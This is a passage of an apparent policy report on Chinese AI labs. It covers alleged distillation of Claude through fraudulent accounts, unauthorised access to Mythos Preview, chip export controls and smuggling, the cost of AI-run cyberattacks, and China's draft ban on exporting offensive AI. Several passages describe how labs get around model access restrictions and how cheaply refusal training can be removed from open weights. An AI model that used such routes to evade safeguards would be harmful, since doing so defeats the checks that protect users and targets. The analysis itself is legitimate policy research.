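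*Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, quotes Tian Feng, who used to head a research institute at SenseTime. He said the whole industry uses distillation and accused Anthropic of trying to "kick away the ladder". The technique is common, but his argument doesn't address the fraudulent accounts. Anthropic later accused SenseTime as well.

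Very little of the evidence is public. In February, Anthropic published totals, an approximate prompt and its grounds for blaming each laboratory. It said it had traced some DeepSeek accounts to particular researchers, and that details attached to Moonshot's requests matched the public profiles of senior staff. It also said it had detected MiniMax's campaign while it was under way, and had seen MiniMax redirect nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours. These are good grounds if Anthropic has described them accurately, but outsiders can't check them because it published no account records or logs.

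The totals could also be too high. Lawfare notes that students, professors, programmers and hobbyists buy access through the same grey market, and Anthropic acknowledges that resellers mix distillation traffic with unrelated requests. Showing that a laboratory used a network of accounts is easier than showing that every request from the network was for training.

### Whether distillation explains the progress

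Kimi K3 seems at first to support the theory. It did well on general benchmarks but could not build one complete exploit in the British and American test. The Decoder suggests that Moonshot trained it mostly on Claude's answers about general knowledge, programming and agent tasks. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so those answers would contain few exploits for Kimi K3 to learn from. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote in April that distilled models don't reproduce the full abilities of the originals, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology*.

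But American models went through the same stage. In February, Opus 4.6 was excellent at programming but almost never exploited a Firefox flaw successfully. The ability to build exploits seems to develop later than general programming ability, so a Chinese model a few months behind the American ones would resemble Kimi K3 whether or not Moonshot had copied anything.

DeepSeek has also reportedly suffered as American companies have tightened their defences. If its progress had slowed just after it lost access to their models, that would be good evidence that it depends on them. But a shortage of chips could also slow its progress.

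GLM-5.3 is harder to explain by distillation. The American agencies say Z.ai distilled GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, but GLM-5.3 appears to be better than either at building exploits, although the scores come from different set-ups. Z.ai credits the model's improvement to practice in simulated workspaces, which fits the exploit results better than copying does.

A model trained on another model's answers can outperform it. If GPT-5.5 solved a task once in ten attempts and Z.ai kept only the successes, a model trained on them might solve it more often than GPT-5.5 does. This works only if there are enough successes to collect, and the public version of GPT-5.5 refuses many of the requests that would produce them. Mythos Preview could solve such tasks, but Anthropic never sold access to it publicly, so Z.ai could hardly have collected its answers in bulk.

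Copying and practice can also work together. Distilled reasoning might make a model good enough to solve a hard task occasionally, and reinforcement learning can then reward those successes. An American model might also have written some of Z.ai's practice tasks. If Anthropic is right that hacking skill grows out of general programming ability, copying harmless programming answers would help a model build exploits too. Most plausibly, distillation saved Chinese laboratories time on general skills, while practice produced most of GLM-5.3's jump in exploit building.

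#### Evidence that would settle it

The best test would be to train the same base model twice, once with the American outputs and once without, and compare the two. Only the labs could do this properly, and they have no reason to publish a result that embarrasses them. Their training records would also help, especially records of who wrote the practice tasks and which model graded the attempts.

Because the weights of the Chinese models are public, outsiders can also test the models for signs of distillation. An American company could add rare but harmless patterns to its answers to suspected distillers, such as an unusual order of steps in a certain kind of proof, then look for the same patterns in the next Chinese release. The agencies already recommend changing answers to suspected distillers, though their aim is to make the answers less useful for training. A match would show that the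 laboratory had trained on the answers, but not how much it had gained from them.

The effect of losing access would be more informative. If American companies shut distillers out for six months and Chinese laboratories stayed four months behind, distillation could not be keeping them close. If the lag doubled soon after the cut-off while their chip supply stayed the same, the evidence that they depend on distillation would be much stronger.

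### Asking for Mythos and getting in without permission

Distillation is a way around refused access, but China also reportedly asked Anthropic directly to let it try Mythos Preview, and the company refused. The request fits what Chinese officials and companies later said about the danger of American models finding flaws in Chinese systems. A spy service would have wanted access just as much, so the request doesn't show how China would have used the model. Anthropic could not have given Chinese defenders the ability to find flaws without also giving them the ability to exploit those flaws.

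Unauthorised users reportedly got into Mythos Preview soon after its announcement. Every company on an access list has employees, contractors and passwords, any one of which could give an intruder a way in. An intruder using someone else's login can query the model only until somebody notices, while a thief who copied the weights could run it indefinitely. Distillation doesn't require the weights, but it takes so many queries that it needs lasting access.

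### The directive of 12 June 2026

On 12 June, the US government barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, then Anthropic's most advanced models. Anthropic responded by switching both off for everyone, Axios' *Global AI wars* reported. Two days earlier, Anthropic had written to the senators about Alibaba, according to Kundu's *Anthropic accuses China's Alibaba of stealing Claude's AI capabilities*. The company had asked Congress to penalise Chinese laboratories.

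A ban on foreigners probably became a ban on everyone because Anthropic could not check every user's nationality. Staff from dozens of countries may share one business account. American export rules can also treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, so even giving access to Anthropic's own foreign employees may have been a problem.

If Moonshot distilled Fable 5, as claimed, it had little time to do so, though it may have been enough. Anthropic published the safety documentation for both models only on 9 June, and Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July. That left a few days before the ban, plus whatever part of the following five weeks Fable was available again. Moonshot's alleged traffic averaged about 250,000 exchanges a day from May to July. Three days at that rate would have given it five times as many exchanges as Anthropic attributed to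 DeepSeek in February.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) slightly supports the claim because it mentions one distillation case that involved Fable or a Mythos-class model. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* says all the campaigns targeted generally available models rather than Mythos. The two accounts can both be true if the model was Fable.

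In late June the Trump administration was still debating how to release the two models, Axios reported. The suspension of Fable had ended by 1 September, when Anthropic released an upgraded version, Fable 5.1.

#### Whether to control the models

The best argument for such controls is that they limit the dangerous ability directly and immediately. A laboratory can't distil answers it never receives, and an intelligence service can't use a closed model if nobody will serve it. Existing export controls don't cover unauthorised distillation, as Osmonbekov (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO*. Lawsuits look unpromising too. A Chinese compliance specialist quoted in Caixin Global's *AI distillation in China leaves US tech giants at odds* (2026) said American companies lobby instead of suing because neither country's law gives them a clear claim.

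Representative Bill Huizenga proposed a bill in April that would punish distillers but not ordinary customers. The government would identify Chinese and Russian entities that improperly copy American models, then consider sanctioning them or adding them to the Commerce Department's blacklist, according to The Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms*. The threat would mean little to Z.ai, which has released its strongest models since being put on that blacklist. Alibaba has more to lose because it sells a great deal abroad.

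The June directive took models away from defenders in America and allied countries but did nothing about people who already used false identities. A security researcher told Axios that he studies the newest models to learn what attackers will soon be able to do. He fears that restrictions will leave defenders less prepared as Chinese models improve. American labs may also become reluctant to reveal their best models if they expect the government to shut those models down.

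Foreign competitors also benefit. The Japanese company Sakana AI launched Fugu Ultra, which switches between publicly available models, and advertised it as free of export-control risk. The claim that it reaches the level of Mythos is only Sakana's own, but the promise of avoiding export controls makes sense to any foreign company that lost Fable overnight.

Restricting access to American models is most useful while nobody else offers the same ability. That period was short for Mythos Preview's ability to build exploits. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 nine weeks after the directive, and foreigners whom Washington had barred from Fable could soon download GLM-5.3.

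## Chips, rented computing power and export controls

Chinese laboratories need chips even if they can copy answers from American models. The United States has restricted sales of the best AI chips to China since 2022, and in November 2026 it extended the restrictions to chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. As with Russia, the controls hinder laboratories that train new models much more than hackers who run existing ones.

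### Training a model and attacking with it

By a common rule of thumb, training a base model takes about 6 arithmetic operations per active parameter for each token of text, and running the finished model takes about 2. (Large models typically use only some of their parameters, the active ones, for any given token.) If a developer trains a model on D tokens and an attack uses T tokens, the training takes

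6D / 2T = 3D / T

times as much computing as the attack. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, and AISI allows 100 million tokens for an attempt on The Last Ones, so the training took as much computing as about 444,000 attempts. The rule is rough because it ignores the extra work that very long texts require, but the difference would still be enormous if it were wrong by a factor of ten.

Training a base model takes thousands of chips with fast connections between them, all working on the same job for weeks. Much of post-training can be done on scattered or slower chips, because in reinforcement learning the model makes many separate attempts at each task, and these can run on different machines. Z.ai added GLM-5.3's hacking skill through post-training, without training a new base model.

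But post-training now needs a lot of computing power too. Qian cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that post-training's share of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined computing rose from about 5% in early 2024 to a projected 55% in late 2026, while base training's share fell from 67% to 7%. A laboratory with a good base model can therefore still run short of chips for post-training.

Running a model takes the least computing power, but the newest open-weight models need much more than the single server that can hold GLM-5.3. Kimi K3's weights take up about 1.56 terabytes. Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, lists a set-up of 64 or more AI chips for the model, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*.

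### The controls since 2022

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| 7 October 2022 | The US restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China |
| 17 October 2023 | It widens the restrictions to weaker chips and more countries |
| 2 December 2024 | It restricts sales of high-bandwidth memory |
| April 2025 | It requires a licence for Nvidia's H20 chip |
| July 2025 | It lifts the H20 restriction, but Beijing then limits imports |
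| January 2026 | It approves sales of the stronger H200, but Beijing tells companies to hold off |
| 19 November 2026 | It restricts the renting of chips in data centres abroad |

The 2022 rules left a gap because they judged a chip partly by how fast it exchanged data with other chips. Nvidia made a version of its H100 for China with slower connections, and DeepSeek trained V3 on it. In 2023 the US replaced connection speed with performance density, a chip's computing power relative to its size, as Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023) explains. The US also required licences for exports to many more countries through which traders could pass chips on to China.

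Nvidia then designed the H20 to fit the new limits. Before the April 2025 licence requirement, China imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s, together equal in computing power to around 220,000 H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). The H100, a 2022 chip, is the usual unit for such comparisons.

Beijing has been partly responsible for the shortage since mid-2025. According to 80,000 Hours (2026), an organisation that gives career advice and covers AI risk, Beijing told companies to hold off buying the H200 because it wants to protect China's own chip industry. H200 exports to China were reportedly still minimal in July 2026. Chinese companies instead bought more than a million Nvidia graphics cards in 2026. These cards are normally used for games and design, and fall just under the American export limits.

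### Smuggled chips

Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total. The 90% range is 290,000 to 1.6 million.

The estimate combines two counts. One adds up the chips that prosecutors and journalists say left legitimate supply chains, then adjusts for false allegations and undetected smuggling. The other multiplies the number of sellers on China's grey market by how much each seems to sell. The medians of the two counts, 530,000 and 700,000, are fairly close, which is reassuring, but both counts depend on guesses about how much smuggling investigators miss. If investigators detect 80% of it, the true total is 1.25 times what they have found, and if they detect 10%, it is ten times.

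Two cases make up almost nine-tenths of the alleged total. In one, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips. The other involves Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. It imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, but Nvidia found the equivalent of only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The missing 50,000 would have the computing power of about 111,000 H100s. Epoch AI considers it possible that none of them reached China.

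Trade statistics provide separate evidence of smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Enforcement seems to reduce the smuggling. When Malaysia began requiring export permits under American pressure, Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80%, 80,000 Hours reports.

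### Rented chips

Chinese companies could legally use Nvidia's best chips by renting them abroad. In 2025, four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia, where their company had rented about 300 servers. Each carried a suitcase with 15 hard drives of training data because the data could have taken months to send over the internet. They planned to train a model there and fly home with it, according to 80,000 Hours.

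Much larger companies also rent computing power abroad. Alibaba rented it in Malaysia from Megaspeed, and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, rents from two of the region's biggest data centre borrowers, according to The Business Times' *‘Data centre financing may hit the brakes’* (2026). The investment bank Natixis cites an estimate that rented foreign capacity made up 23% of China's computing power in 2026 and could have reached 32% in 2027. South-east Asia hosts about two-thirds of this rented capacity, according to The Business Times' *US chip controls to hit Asean data centre boom* (2026).

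In May 2025 the American government warned that supplying chips to a data centre that trains models for Chinese companies was a "red flag" for possible weapons or military intelligence uses, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. But it didn't require a licence for ordinary rentals of computing power.

#### The rule of November 2026

The new rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre that gives a Chinese company more than a set amount of computing power. It covers subsidiaries and access through intermediaries. A data centre that already has the chips needs a licence when it starts renting them to a Chinese company, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The rule also covers Russian companies, because Russia is in the same group of restricted countries. It requires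 licences for most chip shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil.

The limit is 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. An H100 performs 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is

1,979 × 8 = 15,832

and the limit equals

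12,000,000 / 15,832 = about 758 chips

An analyst at S&P Global Ratings equates this limit to about one megawatt of electrical capacity and expects the rule to cover most data centres, according to Toyo Keizai's *"中国依存"が裏目に出た東南アジアのAIデータセンター*. With 758 H100s, the final training run for DeepSeek's V3 would have taken about five months instead of two. A laboratory could therefore train a model like those of late 2024 within the limit, but could hardly train a current frontier model.

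The limit is far too high to stop attacks. Vapor Panda might have needed 21 servers for its whole October campaign. Those servers hold 168 chips, or about 22% of the limit if the chips are H200s, which are as fast as H100s.

Chinese companies also have ways around the rule. They can still lease data centres inside the United States, according to The Straits Times' *New US AI and data centre curbs threaten South-east Asia’s tech ambitions*. The limit applies to one data centre or a linked group, so a company could rent less than the limit from each of several unconnected operators. It couldn't combine these sites for a large training run, but it could run a separate copy of a finished model at each.

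Data centres that already served Chinese customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. The Commerce Department will consider applications case by case, so the rule's effect will depend on how many it approves.

The market reacted before then. *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand* (2026), a Bloomberg report in The Business Times, describes Asian operators trying to sell spare capacity to American buyers. The price of an hour on one of Nvidia's B300 chips fell 7%, from $7.72 at the end of October to $7.19 in late November. The price is weaker evidence that Chinese demand was disappearing than the reported search for new customers, because it had started falling before the rule came out and was still more than 50% higher than a year earlier. The figures come from Liquid Compute, a start-up building an exchange for computing power, whose chief executive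 did not name any of the sellers.

### Huawei's Ascend chips

If Chinese laboratories lose access to American chips, their main alternative is Huawei's Ascend series. David Feith of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, told Congress in June 2026 that Nvidia's leading chips were five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best, and that the gap could reach 17 times by 2027. That forecast roughly matches the specifications in Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. Huawei's next chip, the Ascend 950DT, should perform 2 quadrillion operations a second on 4-bit numbers, while Nvidia's Rubin should perform 35 to 50 quadrillion.

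The 950DT compares better with Nvidia's Rubin in memory, which matters more for running a model than for training one. It has 144 GB, half as much as Rubin, and reads it about a fifth as fast. Eight 950DTs would have 1,152 GB, enough to hold GLM-5.3, the best exploit-building model China has published, at one byte per parameter. A Chinese service could therefore run the model even if it couldn't get any Nvidia chips.

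DeepSeek also found it harder to train models on Huawei's Ascend chips than to run them. In 2025 Chinese officials urged the company to train its planned R2 model on Ascends. Huawei sent engineers to DeepSeek's offices, but they never completed a successful training run, according to eWeek's *DeepSeek’s AI Model Launch Delayed Due to Chip Struggles*. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia for training and kept the Ascends for running the model. Tom's Hardware reports that the company is now trying again to reduce its dependence on Nvidia and is adapting its software to Huawei's system. This attempt may succeed, since both the chips and the software have improved.

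Huawei can make up for weak chips by using more of them. It sells a cluster of 384 Ascend chips that outperforms a cluster of 72 Nvidia chips on some measures, according to Silicon UK's *Chinese Companies Showcase AI Advancements*. But the Huawei cluster needs more than five times as many chips, and Huawei can't make enough. The main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, which supplies a chip with data fast enough to keep it busy. 80,000 Hours reports that only about 16% of Huawei's AI chips in 2026 used Chinese-made memory, while the rest depended on stockpiles, smuggling or slower substitutes. Cheap electricity helps China run inefficient chips but, as Qian points out, doesn't make up for a shortage of chips.

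### How large the American advantage is

Estimates of the American lead in computing power range from about 5 times to about 50, mainly because they compare different things.

| American advantage | What the estimate compares | Who made it |
|---|---|---|
| About 5 times | All AI computing power in each country | AI Futures Project |
| About 16 times | The leading laboratories, including what Chinese ones rent abroad | Institute for Progress |
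| 21 to 49 times | Computing power produced in 2026, with no exports to China or smuggling | Institute for Progress |
| More than 25 times | Nvidia's production in 2026 against Huawei's | Epoch AI |

Researchers usually estimate computing power by multiplying the number of chips of each type by their speed. The result depends on which speed they use, because Nvidia's Blackwell chips are much faster with 4-bit numbers than with 8-bit ones. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, attributes its range of 21 to 49 times to that choice alone.

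80,000 Hours says the United States has 16 times as much computing power as China. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* reports that this figure compares only the two countries' leading laboratories, which is more plausible. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* adds up China's legal imports, smuggled chips, domestic production and rented capacity, and gets the equivalent of 2.8 million H100s, out of about 20 million worldwide. Even if the United States had all the others, it would have only about six times as much as China, which is close to the estimate by the forecasting group AI Futures Project.

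The comparison between laboratories is the more useful one for estimating the lag. The Institute for Progress calculated from past progress that 16 times as much computing power should put American laboratories about 13 months ahead, and that distillation closes about half of the gap. Sixteen is four doublings, so each doubling is worth 13 / 4 = 3.25 months. If R is the American advantage, the lag without distillation is

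3.25 × log₂ R months

Suppose the new rule cut Chinese laboratories off from all their rented chips, and those chips made up 23% of their computing power, as in the national estimate. R would rise from 16 to 16 / 0.77 = 20.8, and the lag would grow by about 1.2 months. A company that rented half of its chips abroad would fall another 3.25 months behind. These figures assume that every doubling of R has the same effect, which may not hold for a skill that appears suddenly, like exploit building.

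### Whether the lag will grow to nine months

In late November, Reuters reported that Z.ai was behind schedule on GLM-5.5, which it had planned to release that month (carried by The Business Times as *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, 2026). The model would have about 3 trillion parameters, four times as many as GLM-5.3. A person familiar with the matter said that better American safeguards against distillation had partly caused the delay, and that the new chip rule could push the launch into the first quarter of 2027 or later.

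Tom's Hardware cites the Reuters report but attributes the existing delay to a lack of chips. The November rule is unlikely to have caused that delay. It took effect on 19 November, when a model due that month should have been nearly finished, and data centres that already served Chinese customers could keep doing so for 90 days. Tighter supply before the rule may have contributed, but Reuters' source didn't say so.

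Moonshot AI is more exposed because it mostly rents its chips abroad. It released major models in July 2025, January 2026 and July 2026. Moonshot expects that losing all its foreign capacity would stretch the usual six months between releases to twelve or more, and one source thought Kimi K4 might not appear until mid-2027. The company has reportedly dropped a $150 million deal for Blackwell chips in Indonesia and is looking for capacity in Europe. At the late-November price for a B300, $150 million would rent about 2,400 chips for a year.

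All of this comes from unnamed people. Moonshot's forecast assumes a complete cut-off, but the rule allows smaller rentals and the department may grant licences. In late November, Z.ai released GLM-5.4, which is built on an existing model with 750 billion parameters. Z.ai claims that a new design lets it match models with 2 to 3 trillion. If that is true, the company can partly make up for the delay without a bigger base model.

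Tom's Hardware forecasts a nine-month lag. It starts from Mozilla's September estimate of three to six months and expects the restrictions on chips and distillation to increase the lag, but it gives no calculation. By the Institute for Progress's scaling, Chinese laboratories would have to lose almost half their computing power, or an equivalent benefit from distillation, for the lag to grow from six months to nine. Losing rented chips alone would not set the average laboratory back that far, but also losing most of the benefit of distillation easily could.

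An index by the testing firm Artificial Analysis also seems to show a widening gap. In late November, the leading Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65. In Mozilla's September report, the best open-weight model trailed the leader by only three points. But Artificial Analysis changed its method in between and added tests on which Chinese models do worse, such as one that measures how often a model makes things up. The index measures general ability rather than hacking, and converting the 18-point gap into months would require older American models' scores on the same scale.

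DeepSeek, Alibaba or Xiaomi could release a stronger model while Z.ai and Moonshot wait for chips, in which case the delay would not widen China's lag. A nine-month lag is a plausible forecast for the first half of 2027, but nobody has measured a lag that long.

### What an attack costs to run

Chip shortages could also limit attackers by making models expensive to run. AISI estimated the cost of a 100-million-token attempt on its ranges at the prices that developers advertise:

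| Model | One attempt | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | $85 | $85,000 |
| GLM-5.2 | $46 | $46,000 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | $1.19 | $1,190 |

For the price of 1,000 attempts with Opus 4.6, an attacker could make about 71,000 with V4 Pro. But cheap attempts are useful only if some of them succeed. The average cost of a success is

cost per attempt / success rate

AISI didn't report that any of these three models completed The Last Ones, so the cost of a completed attack is unknown. If Opus 4.6 succeeded once in 100 attempts, each success would cost $8,500. V4 Pro would cost the same per success if it succeeded once in about 7,100 attempts. But it might never succeed, because if it stalls at the same step every time for lack of a skill, more attempts won't help.

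For the narrow tasks, AISI also made a fairer comparison, using only tasks that both models in a pair solved every time. GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task and Opus 4.6 cost $15.17, or 2.5 times as much, compared with 1.8 times before this restriction. V4 Pro cost $0.28 and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50, about 45 times as much, compared with 71 times before. The comparison leaves out the hardest tasks, where the weaker model sometimes fails and its cost per success rises.

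Export controls would have to raise prices enormously to matter to someone using V4 Pro. The AI Futures Project estimates that the controls make computing power about 60% more expensive for Chinese companies. If DeepSeek passed the whole increase on to users, an attempt would cost $1.90 instead of $1.19.

Attackers who want privacy pay more because they have to rent a whole server for themselves. Eight B300 chips cost about $58 an hour to rent in late November, or $41,000 for a 30-day month, even when they sit idle.

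### What the controls have achieved

Supporters argue that the controls delay Chinese labs by months and limit how many large models China can train and run. Anthropic wants tighter chip controls and action against distillation, and argues that democracies could have a commanding lead by 2028. It competes with the Chinese labs, so it would benefit from both measures.

There is fairly good evidence that export controls delay Chinese AI labs. DeepSeek lost time when it tried to train on Huawei chips, and Moonshot, which has a strong incentive to look for substitutes, reportedly doesn't expect to find enough computing power inside China. The size of the delay is much less certain. If chips cost Chinese companies 60% more, the same budget buys 62.5% as many, which means a delay of about 2.2 months by the Institute for Progress's scaling. That estimate predates the November rule and accounts only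 for the higher price.

Chinese laboratories have less computing power partly because of the controls and partly because they have less money. Kyle Chan, who testified to the House Select Committee on China in April 2026, cited a shortage of capital as well as chips. China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do, according to 80,000 Hours. Even without the controls, they couldn't afford as many chips as their American rivals.

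The lag in hacking ability that AISI measured also narrowed between 2025 and 2026 despite the controls. But Chinese laboratories could still rent computing power, smuggle chips and distil other developers' models in that period, so this is better evidence about leaky controls than about strict ones.

China probably would have kept backing Huawei even if the United States had sold it more chips. Beijing wants its own chip industry, and it kept discouraging purchases of American chips after Washington loosened the rules for the H20 and H200. This weakens critics' argument that the controls push China to build that industry. The Institute for Progress expects American sales to add to China's computing power instead of replacing domestic chips, because Huawei can't meet demand.

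Huawei is also falling further behind in quantity. Epoch AI expects it to produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1% in 2028 if it can't get foreign memory. The critics could still be right over a longer period. If Chinese companies learn to make enough of this kind of memory themselves, the United States will lose its main means of slowing them.

The restrictions have encouraged Chinese developers to use chips more efficiently, as the Bank of Finland's research institute, BOFIT, notes in its *Weekly Review 34/2026*. But American laboratories can copy the methods that Chinese ones publish and apply them to far more chips. Efficiency therefore helps a Chinese laboratory reach a given level of capability sooner, but it doesn't necessarily narrow the gap with the leader.

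Critics also argue that chip controls can't stop gains from post-training, and GLM-5.3 supports this argument. But a laboratory can probably improve the same base model only so many times before it needs a better base model or much more training. Z.ai's plan for a model four times as large suggests that the company doesn't expect post-training alone to be enough.

Chip controls can delay the next model, though they can't withdraw models that people have already downloaded. If GLM-5.5 appears in March 2027 instead of November 2026, hackers who rely on Z.ai's downloads will get it four months later, and defenders will have that extra time to fix the flaws it could exploit.

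## China's draft ban on exporting offensive AI

On 16 October 2026, five weeks before Washington restricted rented chips, China's Ministry of Commerce and Ministry of Science and Technology published draft export controls on AI. The draft would ban exports of AI for writing malicious code and require licences for the core technology of China's strongest models. Within three weeks, two Chinese companies announced models with deliberately reduced hacking skills, which makes tests of such models a weaker measure of Chinese laboratories' abilities.

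### What the draft covers

The draft would add 40 technologies to China's catalogue of banned and restricted exports, 23 of them in AI and the rest in solar power and biomedicine. The Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal counts 6 bans and 17 licence requirements among the AI entries in its *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026). The entries and exemptions that matter most for hacking are these:

| Technology or activity | Treatment in the draft |
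|---|---|
| AI-driven generation and mutation of malicious code | Ban |
| AI-assisted network attack | Ban |
| Powerful AI agents built mainly for defence, core government or critical infrastructure | Ban |
| AI-assisted discovery of vulnerabilities | Licence |
| Core technology of the largest or "world-leading" models | Licence |
| Open-source releases of AI technology | Automatic licence |
| Technology that is already public | Exempt |
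| Use of a restricted model through an app, website or programming interface | Exempt |

The draft is more lenient on finding flaws than on using them in attacks. In an explanation reprinted by the Chinese news site IT Home, the ministry justified the proposed ban by saying that malicious-code technology could help "non-state actors or malicious entities" attack critical infrastructure, the defence industry or government systems.

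A model needs a licence if it passes any one of three thresholds, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). It must have taken at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train, have at least 2 trillion parameters, or be "world-leading". The last of these means a place in the global top 10 for overall performance, a specialised ability, usage, safety, training efficiency or something similar. The draft names no ranking body, and rankings often disagree, so officials would have a lot of discretion. (The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) ties the thresholds to models trained on "important data", meaning data whose leak could harm national security or the economy. Jincheng Tongda & Neal treats that as a separate entry.)

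The two numerical thresholds are a poor guide to hacking skill. No Chinese model released by 20 October had reached the first, for computing, and the largest had used only about a fifth of that amount. Kimi K3 passes the second, for parameters. GLM-5.3, China's best published model for building exploits, falls well short of it with about 750 billion parameters, so it would have needed a licence only if officials had judged it world-leading. Z.ai's planned GLM-5.5, with about 3 trillion parameters, would need a licence regardless of its hacking skill.

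The public could comment until 15 November, according to etnet's *《中國要聞》商務部、科技部：擬禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物醫藥、光伏三個領域40項技術* (2026). Two days after that deadline, Ding and Anderson still described the rules as a draft in Bloomberg. The bans and licensing requirements don't bind anyone until the ministries publish the final catalogue. But since 16 October, companies have had to register exports of the listed technologies, including exports already under way. ChinaTalk found no such interim system in earlier revisions of the catalogue, and thinks Beijing is collecting data to help it decide what to license.

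### Open weights and online access

The draft covers open weights. Jincheng Tongda & Neal explains that giving them to a foreign customer counts as an export even if the Chinese company keeps the intellectual property. Publishing them for everyone would be easier. Global Times reports in *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety* that the ministry promises automatic licences for open-source releases, which would let companies export as soon as they register.

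An automatic licence does not allow the export of technology on the banned list, and it is unclear whether that list could include a general-purpose model. GLM-5.3 can write exploits, but Z.ai built it for programming and many other tasks. The law firm links the bans to uses involving sensitive systems and says a product's intended purpose may affect how officials classify it. A model like GLM-5.3 would probably escape the ban if officials go by purpose, but might not if they go by what it can do. One small clue to their thinking is that the registration form has a question about exports made without a contract, which ChinaTalk thinks may refer to open-source releases.

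The new rules do not cover GLM-5.3 because its weights are already public. ChinaTalk notes that this exemption gives companies a reason to publish large models before the final catalogue takes effect.

Foreigners could also keep using a restricted model through its developer's own service. A hacker abroad could misuse the model this way, but the developer could monitor such users and cut them off. The exemption mentions only restricted models, so it leaves open whether a company could offer a banned hacking tool the same way.

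The catalogue restricts technologies regardless of destination, so its rules would also cover exports to Russia. But the ministry promises easier terms for cooperation among members of the China-backed World AI Cooperation Organization. Russian hackers who want the weights of a future Chinese model would depend on its developer getting permission to publish them.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro, Hy4 and Qwen

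Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3.1 Pro on 24 October and planned to publish its weights by 4 November. The company had removed cyber-related data from the model's training text and practice tasks but kept general programming, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow*. Moonshot said it did not want to release open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

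On Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting flaws, K3.1 Pro scored 81.0%, and a similar version without the restrictions scored 90.5%. The restrictions doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but K3.1 Pro still did better than its predecessor, Kimi K3. This fits Anthropic's account of Mythos Preview, whose hacking skill grew out of better programming and reasoning. A lab that keeps improving those general skills probably can't keep hacking ability down just by leaving out training on hacking.

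Tencent's Hy4 followed on 4 November. It is much smaller, with 770 billion parameters according to Berliner Zeitung's *Tencent Hy4*, so it falls below the draft's size threshold. Reuters' *Tencent rolls out AI model trained with limited cybersecurity data* reports that Tencent kept training material on finding and repairing flaws but filtered out exploit development, reverse engineering and penetration testing. This is close to the draft's distinction between discovery and attack. In the same article, Sunil and Baptista report that Tencent's internal specialists found no sign that Hy4 would give extra help with break-ins. Tencent promised to publish the weights and a safety report later.

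Ding and Anderson report that Alibaba also scaled down the offensive abilities of its recent models, but they don't say how. Alibaba went further than the other two companies by releasing the latest version of its flagship Qwen model without weights. Z.ai had held back GLM-5.3's weights in August, but only for two weeks of safety work.

K3.1 Pro has had no known independent cyber test, so the size of its reduction is a developer's claim. The joint test by UK AISI and CAISI covered only Kimi K3. The published claims about Hy4 come from Tencent, and there is no number for the reduction in Hy4 or Qwen.

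Filtering should last longer than refusal training, because users can cheaply train a model to stop refusing but would have to teach it any skill it never learned. Xiaojian Li, who founded the AI safety firm Fangcun AI, told Ding and Anderson that filtering offers a good balance of cost and effectiveness but can't eliminate the risk. Z.ai added most of GLM-5.3's exploit-building skill through post-training in about two months, and a well-funded buyer, such as an intelligence service with engineers, chips and a stock of practice tasks, could try the same with K3.1 Pro. A criminal who downloads the model and uses it without further training still gets the weaker version.

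Ding and Anderson present the new models as following the government's proposal. The models did come after the draft, but it can't fully explain Moonshot's decision. Moonshot announced K3.1 Pro only eight days after the draft, far too little time to filter the training data and then train a model with about 3 trillion parameters. The company must have started earlier, perhaps because of its own concerns or signals from officials. According to ChinaTalk, Reuters reported on 7 July that regulators were considering limits on foreign access to China's best models.

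### Why Beijing might want the rule

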